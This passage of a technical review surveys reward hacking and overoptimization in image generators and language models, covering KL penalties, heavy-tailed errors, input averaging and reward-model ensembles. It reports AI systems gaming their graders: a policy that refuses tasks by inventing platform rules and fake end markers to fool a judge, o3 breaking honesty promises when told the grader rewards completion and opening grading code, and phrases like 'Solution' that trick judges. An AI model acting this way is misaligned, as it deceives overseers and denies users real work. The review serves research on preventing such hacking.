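For a pattern with F = 0.6, the expected advantage is about +0.96 at q = 0.21 and −0.08 at q = 0.64. On easy problems such an exploit does worse than an honest attempt, so training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues found that weighting propensity by expected advantage separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with a score of 0.993. The two sets of problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

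The study is good evidence about which flaw grows first once several are within reach, but not about how often flaws come within reach in ordinary training. The three control runs, which had no planted flaws, showed no exploitation. All the evidence comes from one small policy, and the 12 runs started from just three fine-tuned versions of it. The effect of the planted dose, tested on its own, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). A KL penalty could also change the results, since it penalizes the policy for making a rare answer common.

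### Following the judge's gradient

Exposure doesn't apply to gradient ascent directly on pixels, because no policy limits the search. Ascent can reach a texture that no generator would produce, whereas training on samples has to start from something the policy already produces. So far, this contrast is only an inference from how the methods work.

Evidence from language models supports the part of the argument about sampling. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a policy that never samples a correct answer, and the same must hold for exploits. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that even at the positions in a text where training had changed a model's predictions most, the trained model's preferred token had rarely been very unlikely before training. Training promoted very unlikely tokens more often when the algorithm allowed larger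 increases in a token's probability at each update, as it did in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

Reweighting alone would not let a rare exploit take over, however. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) analyzes an ideal case in which training shifts probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. The probability of every accepted output then grows by the same factor. If 20% of answers are correct and 0.01% are accepted exploits, perfect training would leave exploits at 0.05%. But actual training adjusts weights that all prompts share. Learning to solve one hard problem may help little with the next, whereas the habit of writing "Solution" and stopping carries over to every problem. This is probably how an exploit grows faster than correct answers.

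If access to the gradient widens the search, image generators trained with it should be more likely to exploit the scorer's flaws. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suggested this in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2 in five ways to score higher on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The original generator scored 0.170. People then compared the results.

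| Method | Uses the judge's gradient? | ImageReward | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| Training on the original model's images, weighted by reward | No | 0.438 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| ReFL, which scores a one-step prediction of the finished picture | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| RAFT, which trains on its own best-scoring images | No | 0.338 | 5 |

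ReFL had by far the highest score, but people ranked it fourth. DRaFT scored nearly as high as reinforcement learning, but people ranked it lower. Both gradient methods tended to produce overdetailed pictures with high-frequency noise, which resembles a mild form of the textures from pixel ascent.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. RAFT doesn't use the gradient, and it came last because its training diverged. In the reinforcement learning run, the team also added part of the generator's original training objective to prevent overoptimization, and limited each update very tightly. The team offered the link with gradients as a hypothesis, but *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) later stated it as a fact in a review of related work, without a new test.

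*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers better evidence, because it changes the gradient without retraining the judge. It trains generators on gradients from a smoothed version of the reward, obtained by making small changes to the generator's weights and images. This reduced reward hacking. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from sharp local variations in the judge's score, which a gradient can follow but random samples would mostly miss.

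Sampling may also seem safer partly because it is slower and had done less optimizing. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared images from DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs only scores, and AlignProp, which uses the gradient, after both had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. Both sets had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. The paper describes reinforcement learning as somewhat less prone to overoptimization but slower to learn. Raising the number of DDPO updates per round of sampling from 2 to 100 made the aesthetic score rise faster, but the images did worse with judges not used in training.

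Sampling doesn't prevent reward hacking in image generators. A generator trained with DDPO, which uses no gradient from the judge, still wrote "sixx ttutttas" above its turtles, and Hong and colleagues found distorted objects under every reward they used for reinforcement learning. For a distortion that the judge can't detect, F equals q in the expected-advantage formula, so training neither discourages the flaw nor spreads it. Sampling probably protects against adversarial textures, because the generator would almost never produce them by chance, but not against flaws the generator already produces.

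### Exploits that a policy assembles or works out

A sampled policy can develop beyond its original habits, because each update changes what it will sample next. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw an elaborate exploit emerge that they had not planted. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. The judge had learned from the scores and written reasoning of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also supplied the gold score.

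The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. The team read the answers and found that the policy had stopped helping. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it claimed that the platform's rules prohibited such writing. It then wrote a fake marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning what the user had requested. All 100 answers that the team inspected used this strategy. The strategy also fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after the team rewrote that judge's instructions to target it. On a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

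An audit of the starting policy would be unlikely to have predicted this, because an ordinary model is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence by chance. The policy probably built it in stages. Its reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a phrase that slightly raised the chance of a high score slightly increased the reward. Once that phrase had become common, the policy could sample additions to it. The yes-or-no verdicts in the study by Lyu and colleagues gave less reward for partial progress, and their runs stopped at step 300. The starting model still mattered, since two policies built from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark after the same training.

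Llama-3.1-8B answers without any written reasoning about its judge. More capable models sometimes reason about how they will be graded, which could make propensity depend on what they believe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

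| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Fourteen coding evaluations of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar but less uniform trend. The later model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make its usual behavior rare. If beliefs about a judge's flaws work the same way, sampling a policy before training would measure its propensity only under its current beliefs, and the result could become outdated as soon as the policy learned more about the judge.

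o3 learned from the documents what the grader rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can discover an unknown flaw by reasoning. But there is some evidence that models look for such information. In evaluations designed to reveal this behavior, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. They also cite a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a concealed set of tests. Those tests were ordinary programs, and it is unclear how well the same approach would work against a learned judge. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal every attempt. In Anthropic's own monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8, about 5% of sampled training episodes contained internal signs that the model was representing a grader, even where neither the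 prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

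## Keeping the generator close to where it started

One way to keep an optimizer from exploiting a judge's errors is to limit the outputs it can reach. People who make images this way search the outputs of a generator instead of all possible pixel grids. Developers of language models penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, or stop optimizing early. These measures don't correct the judge's errors, so they work only if the exploits are harder to reach than the improvements.

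### From pixels to generators

Ascent on raw pixels does not restrict which image can result. The number of possible 224 × 224 color images has about 362,500 digits, and nearly all of those images are noise. VQGAN narrows the choice by building each picture from a grid of entries in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned from real images. With 1,024 entries and a 14 × 14 grid, for example, the number of possible pictures has about 590 digits. That is still enormous, but the decoder cannot produce most kinds of pixel noise.

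The generator can still produce bad pictures. Crowson and colleagues found that searching VQGAN's latent space without constraints tended to give unstructured images, and that averaging over altered copies of the image only partly helped. They added a penalty on large latent values, which pushes codes that carry little information toward zero. This works much like a KL penalty because it penalizes distance from a fixed point.

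A diffusion model constrains the search further because, at every step, its prediction pulls the image toward something plausible. This protection depends on the model's weights staying fixed. Methods such as DDPO and DRaFT change the weights, so outputs that were once very unlikely can become common. *GARDO* describes training a model to render legible text, after which a request for a storefront with a word on it produced a noisy, unrealistic picture with a blurred background. Keeping the generator close to its original behavior during this kind of training takes an explicit limit.

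### Penalties, budgets and early stopping

The usual limit is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times the divergence from the expected score. For a diffusion model the divergence is easy to compute. If the trained and original models would next move the image to means μ and μ₀, with the same variance σ² for each pixel value, the divergence at that step is

‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

and the penalty adds this up over all the steps.

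A developer can instead set a maximum divergence K and adjust β during training to stay near it. Early stopping needs neither β nor K, but someone has to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues object that DDPO and AlignProp rely on people inspecting images to make that decision, and that this does not scale.

In best-of-n, keeping n small limits the divergence and also gives a stricter guarantee. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, so selection can multiply its probability by at most n. With n = 16, an exploit the generator produces once in a million tries will be chosen at most 16 times in a million.

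*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL budget guarantees a low exploit rate only if the budget and the starting policy's own exploit rate are both small. The table gives the highest exploit rate that each budget allows.

| Starting rate of exploits | Budget of 0.1 | Budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 58% |

A divergence of 2 is small for reinforcement learning, but it allows an exploit to grow from one in a million outputs to nearly a fifth of them.

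### The tilted optimum

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty follows from a short derivation. For a single prompt, the policy has to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

while its probabilities add up to 1. Adding a little probability to output y changes this objective at the rate

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β

At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every output. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

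π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes, the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only optimum. The same argument covers images, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) uses the formula for diffusion models.

The weakness shows up when we compare a bad output b with a good output g:

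π*(b) / π*(g) = [π₀(b) / π₀(g)] · exp([r(b) − r(g)] / β)

For a given penalty strength β, the final odds between two outputs depend only on their starting odds and the difference in their scores from the judge. Suppose β = 0.1 and the judge gives a bad output 1 point more than a good one. The odds of the bad output then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the bad output is gibberish that started at odds of 1 to 10²⁰, it remains practically impossible. If it is a fluent, flattering answer that started at odds of 1 to 99, it ends up ahead by about 222 to 1. The penalty therefore works well against adversarial textures and their counterparts in text, but poorly against flaws that resemble the generator's ordinary output.

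With a yes-or-no judge, the penalty cannot separate accepted exploits from correct answers. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that, for any β, exploits make up the same share of a prompt's accepted answers at the optimum as at the start.

The penalty also discourages good outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. *GARDO* tries to reduce this effect by penalizing only suspicious images. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that scores lower under the training judge, then subtracts the average of that share under two other judges. Penalizing only the roughly 10% of images with the largest difference was enough to prevent reward hacking in its experiments.

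*GARDO* also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty does not stall learning. But each replacement allows the policy to move further. If training reached the ideal optimum before every replacement, k rounds would produce

π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y) / β)

Ten rounds with β = 1 would end in the same place as one round with β = 0.1. A penalty relative to a reference that moves each round therefore limits how far the generator drifts in each round but not in total.

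### Does the penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained with several values of β and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. The runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a lower divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score at any given divergence.

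The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. This may be because the tilted optimum is the policy with the highest *proxy* score for its divergence, so a penalty favors the changes that most increase the judge's score for the divergence they add, including changes the judge rewards by mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

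Other studies report clear benefits from a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an image generator whose KL penalty adapted during training produced fewer blank white backgrounds and kept its reward high.

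Liu and colleagues, whose generator had begun adding people and drifting toward anime, found three measures that stabilized training and delayed the onset of hacking:

- a pretraining loss, which keeps training the generator on its original task alongside the reward
- a KL penalty
- regulated clipping, which adjusts the limits on how much one update can change the probability of a denoising step

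These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues compare policies at the same divergence, while the finding that hacking starts later comes from comparing them at the same point in training. Suppose that by step 1,000, an unpenalized run has reached a divergence of 100 and is well past its peak gold score, while a penalized run has reached only 25 and is close to its peak. The penalized policy is better at that step. But the unpenalized run passed through 25 earlier, and if Gao and colleagues' result holds, its gold score was just as high then. The penalty would still be useful, since developers can rarely measure the gold score often enough to know when to stop.

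A fairer test compares policies with similar proxy scores. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* lists figures for roughly this comparison, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore.

| Version | PickScore (proxy) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.34 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 23.41 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
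| Trained with a KL penalty | 23.31 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

The penalty reduced the gain in PickScore by about a tenth. Of the other two judges, one scored the penalized version slightly higher and the other scored it lower, so the penalty brought no clear improvement. But these scores do not measure variety, which a penalty may protect.

Limiting the size of each update may do more than slow the policy's drift from its starting point. PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, discourages large departures from a *recent* version of the policy. This makes divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues say they do not know why. Clipping in image training works on the same principle, so it too may have benefits beyond those of early stopping.

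### Reward, prompt alignment and diversity compared

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise the LAION aesthetic score, using 40 simple animal prompts. The paper's method, DAV, first searches for high-scoring images that the current generator could plausibly produce, aiming at the tilted distribution. It then trains the generator to imitate those images, and repeats both steps.

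The second step minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. With π* as the target, the usual KL(π ‖ π*) is small if everything the policy produces is likely under the target, even if the policy produces only one kind of picture. KL(π* ‖ π) is large when the policy rarely produces something that the target often produces, so minimizing it encourages variety.

DAV's target is relative to the *current* generator, so the generator can still drift far from the original over many rounds. A second version, DAV-KL, penalizes moving away from the original model.

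| Method | Aesthetic score (reward) | ImageReward (prompt alignment) | LPIPS (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |

LPIPS is the average perceptual difference between pairs of images. The figures are averages over three runs. Lee and colleagues applied early stopping to DDPO and DRaFT, using the last saved version of each before it over-optimized. DAV-KL still reached about the same reward as both, with much better prompt alignment and more variety. The ImageReward figures for DDPO and DRaFT varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.64, so the difference between them is weak evidence that either method is better.

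This is good evidence that stopping early does not make all methods equal, but DAV differs from DDPO in several ways besides the KL penalty. Comparing DAV with DAV-KL isolates the penalty, which lowered the reward by 1.05 and improved both of the other measures. An earlier version of DAV, saved when its aesthetic score was about 7, might have looked just as good as DAV-KL. Testing Gao and colleagues' result on images would require that comparison. All three measures come from learned models, without human ratings.

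How a method applies the penalty matters. Kang and colleagues added KL penalties to DDPO and DRaFT at a range of strengths, but their own KL-regularized method, SQDF, mostly gave better alignment and variety for the same reward. When they limited the number of queries to the judge, PPO with a KL penalty reached an aesthetic score of only 6.63, and its ImageReward score fell to −1.35.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate rewards for unfinished images, and periodically reset its active neurons. At similar training rewards, this method gave better ImageReward scores than a KL penalty did.

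### When a small divergence allows an enormous score

The tilted optimum assumes that the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy is finite, which may not be true if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average U while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

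The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. Each such output scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If outputs scoring above t originally had probability F(t), the cost is roughly

(c/t) · log [(c/t) / F(t)]

The table takes c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, F(t) = e^(−t), which is light.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
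|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can leave 99.999% of its outputs essentially unchanged and get the whole gain in average score from a rare output with an extremely high score. If the heavy tail comes from the scorer's error and true quality is light-tailed, average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With the exponential tail, relying on rarer outputs doesn't let the policy stay closer to where it started for the same gain.

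A fixed budget may make the problem worse. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the judge, and how extreme the exploits are. Once its average score is large, it can use more extreme exploits within the same budget by letting ordinary quality fall, which lowers its score very little.

Tests of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, found little sign of heavy tails in their scores. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. A further test searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the starting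 model and gain only about 0.026 in average score. A stronger search might find worse cases, and newer reward models could behave differently.

Many of the failures in earlier experiments cannot come from heavy tails, because CLIP's cosine score and the reward from a yes-or-no verifier never exceed 1. Developers can impose a similar limit on a reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, which replaces the raw score with the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats a reference answer. This keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but a policy in an earlier experiment still collapsed into answering "Thought process:" when that answer earned at most 1.

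Another option is to replace the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyzes the Rényi divergence, which for a chosen α > 1 is

log(average under π₀ of [π(y) / π₀(y)]^α) / (α − 1)

Raising the ratio to a power heavily penalizes making an extremely rare output much more likely, even if it remains rare. In the last row of the table above, the heavy-tailed policy has a KL divergence of 0.0003 but a Rényi divergence of about 18 with α = 2. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the score from being inflated without bound.

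However, light tails alone do not make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and *independent* of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. This seems to contradict the decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because real errors depend on quality.

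In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but on mediocre ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet an output that scores above 4 is hundreds of times more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error than one whose quality is above 4. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to zero, its value without optimization.

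## Averaging over altered inputs and several judges

A KL penalty limits how far a generator can move, whatever the judge rewards. Other remedies make the judge's mistakes harder to exploit without limiting the generator's movement. They require a high score across many altered copies of an output, or from several judges. This works well against exploits that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels or on one judge's quirks, but poorly against those that survive the alterations or fool every judge.

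### Altered copies of an image

Crowson and colleagues steadied VQGAN-CLIP's gradient by averaging the loss over copies of the image altered with random crops, flips, geometric distortions, color shifts and noise. A crop can cut out the object the caption mentions, but they found this caused no trouble in practice.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, used similar averaging as a defense against exploits. They define the AugCLIP score of an image I as

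AugCLIP(I, c) = E[CLIP(I′, c)]

where c is the caption, I′ is a random alteration of I, and E is the average over alterations. The alterations shift the image, resize it, change its colors or blank out part of it.

In one test, they started from a picture of a dog made by the generator BigGAN and adjusted its latent vector to match "A photo of a cat". Raising the plain CLIP score changed the colors slightly and left a dog, while raising AugCLIP soon produced a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so it barely distinguished the cat from the recolored dog. In the plain CLIP run, BigGAN kept the picture looking like a dog instead of noise, but it did not prevent the score from rising without a cat appearing.

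Averaging works because a cat still looks like a cat after a shift or a change of color, and CLIP's training images show cats in many positions and colors. A finely tuned pattern depends on exact pixel values. Suppose such a pattern adds 0.10 to the score only in the exact position where the optimizer placed it, while ears and whiskers add 0.05 wherever they appear. Direct ascent synthesis shifts the image randomly by up to 56 pixels in each direction, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 positions. Averaged over all of them, the pattern adds less than 0.00001 and the ears and whiskers still add 0.05.

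Many real patterns are less fragile, and most of the ordinary adversarial images that Crawford and colleagues tested survived random alterations. An optimizer that works on the altered copies can also search for patterns that survive alteration. This may be why VQGAN-CLIP's images often kept patches of unwanted texture even with averaging.

FuseDream's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much exploitation remains. The benchmark tests whether a model can match each of 30,000 images to the right caption among 100 candidates. Liu and colleagues ran it once with CLIP, which had guided the search, and once with a separately trained model.

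| Images | CLIP picked the right caption | Separate model picked the right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep, an earlier CLIP-guided method | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 98.5% | 66.1% |

BigSleep's pictures scored higher than real photographs when CLIP measured how well they matched their captions, but the separate model could match fewer than a third of them to their captions. FuseDream's pictures also scored higher than real photographs with CLIP, and came close to them with the separate model. FuseDream also used better starting points and a different search method, so averaging may explain only part of the improvement.

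Different alterations remove different faults. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, used CLIP to shape 3D objects by scoring pictures of each object from many angles. Without alterations, the results were noisy and incoherent. The kinds of alteration used in FuseDream brought out textures but scattered them through space. Placing the object against random backgrounds condensed it into a single body, and combining these backgrounds with the FuseDream alterations gave clearer matches to the captions. Random changes of perspective then removed stray textures from behind an apple tree, but made a plate of food look almost like a cartoon. An alteration can therefore remove wanted detail along with the exploit.

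### The worst nearby image

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* replaces the average with a minimum. It gives an image x the lowest score that the judge r would give to any image within a small distance ρ:

min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

The approximation on the right assumes the score changes linearly over that short distance, and it shows that the method penalizes steepness. With ρ = 0.01, an image's score of 0.90 falls to 0.89 where the slope is 1 and to 0.60 where the slope is 30.

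Before generating the image, the method nudges the generator's weights in the direction that most lowers the score. It then moves the image one small step in the same way and computes the training gradient from there.

The idea rests on the hypothesis that a judge is least reliable where its score is steep. In the paper's test, as a generator trained on Human Preference Score v2 (HPS), steeper HPS scores went with lower PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Steepness and quality could both have changed simply because training went on, so the effect of smoothing is better evidence. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one of the two test sets.

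| Training | HPS (the reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with smoothing | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised its reward, but PickScore fell below its level before training. With smoothing, all three scores rose, including the reward, so smoothing does not work by holding the optimizer back, as a KL penalty does. However, AlignProp alone had barely raised its reward, so part of the large improvement with smoothing may come from more effective optimization. The gains were smaller with ReFL, and on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL with smoothing left PickScore almost unchanged from before training.

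In a study with 17 people, the smoothed versions won 57% to 68% of comparisons on appearance and on match with the prompt. The paper describes this study as too small to be conclusive. Smoothing is also unlikely to correct a broad bias, such as HPS's toward vivid colors, because nearby images are just as vivid.

### Paraphrases as the counterpart in text

Shifting an image slightly changes most of its pixel values but not its subject. The closest equivalent for text is a paraphrase. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models still score the better of two answers higher after changes that should not affect the ranking. Their 28 alterations include paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation and shorter variable names in code.

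All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy on altered inputs, often doing worse than guessing. In the original test, models could take a shortcut by judging math answers by their format, because every correct answer had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ, by minimizing

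(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where x is the prompt, s is the score in the training data, and α, here 10, sets the weight on consistency. AugCLIP leaves its judge frozen, whereas this method retrains it, but both discourage scores that depend on the exact form of the input.

| Questions | Original pairs: standard model | Original pairs: consistent model | Altered pairs: standard model | Altered pairs: consistent model |
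|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The consistent model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also handled most of the other kinds of alteration better. However, it was less accurate on the original pairs. It did worse on safety questions in both sets, perhaps because its training data contained no examples aimed at safety.

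The benefit carried over to optimization. When each reward model selected the best of 64 answers, Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, rated the consistent model's choices better in up to 59% of cases. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, so its judgments may have been biased toward the reward model trained on them. No people rated the chosen answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to test reward models built on newer language models.

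A developer could instead keep the judge frozen and average its scores over several paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues' search for phrases similar to their master keys offers some indirect evidence on whether this would help. On grade-school math, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time and "Let me solve it step by step." 42.8% of the time. It accepted "Thought process:" 21.1% of the time and "mental process" 16.1%. Averaging over such variants would reduce the reward for these openers only slightly. It would reduce the reward for "Solution" more, because GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time but "The solution" only 7.6%.

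Paraphrasing answers can defeat only exploits that depend on particular words. A faithful paraphrase would keep flattery and false claims of correctness, because they are part of an answer's meaning, and an empty answer would still be empty. Paraphrasing can also hide real differences in quality, because a fluent paraphraser may tidy up a clumsy answer. Altering images carries less of this risk, since a random crop seldom improves a picture.

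### Asking one judge several times

A majority vote leaves the answer alone and samples the judge's verdict repeatedly. If a judge accepts a bad answer with probability p each time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Taking the majority of five independent verdicts from the same judge turns a 20% chance of acceptance into 6%, but an 80% chance into 94%. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, so it corrects occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more frequent.

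Zhao and colleagues combined voting with written reasoning, but the effect was inconsistent across subjects as well as across judges. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school math. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on grade-school math rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The written reasoning probably caused most of these changes, because voting alone would rarely overturn a judge's most likely verdict, but the team did not test the two separately.

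### Combining different judges

Different judges may make different mistakes even when they have similar training. Lee and Chang found this when they used Dream Fields, an earlier 3D method, to optimize objects against one CLIP model. That model picked the right caption for 93.5% of the objects, but another CLIP model did so for only 59.8%. Optimizing against both models would have reduced the benefit of exploiting the first model's mistakes.

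One test of using several judges added together the losses from two CLIP models. The larger model produced noise when used alone, perhaps because a larger model has more adversarial images to find. Combining it with the smaller model produced coherent objects, and some, such as a bonsai tree and a bunch of flowers, had finer detail than the smaller model had produced alone. A pizza came out worse, possibly because the two models gave their highest scores to different versions of it. This evidence consists of pictures without scores, and the extra CLIP models in direct ascent synthesis helped only slightly.

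The quantitative evidence is stronger for reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble, a group of judges that score the same output. The first takes the mean score, and the second takes the lowest. The third, uncertainty weighting, subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, which penalizes disagreement.

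The following made-up example has five judges and λ = 0.5.

| Output | Individual scores | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Exploit that fools one judge | 3.0 from one, 0.2 from four | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Exploit that fools every judge | 3.0 from all five | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

An exploit that inflates a single judge's score enough will win under the mean, while the two conservative rules will reject it. None of the three rules can reject an exploit that fools every judge.

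Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. A model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the gold score. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles beat the average single reward model's final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The conservative rules for combining scores showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

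Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the team added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before the judges' errors do serious harm.

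### Why shared errors limit the benefit

The five judges in that experiment had learned from a model's labels, which may be easier to imitate than human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

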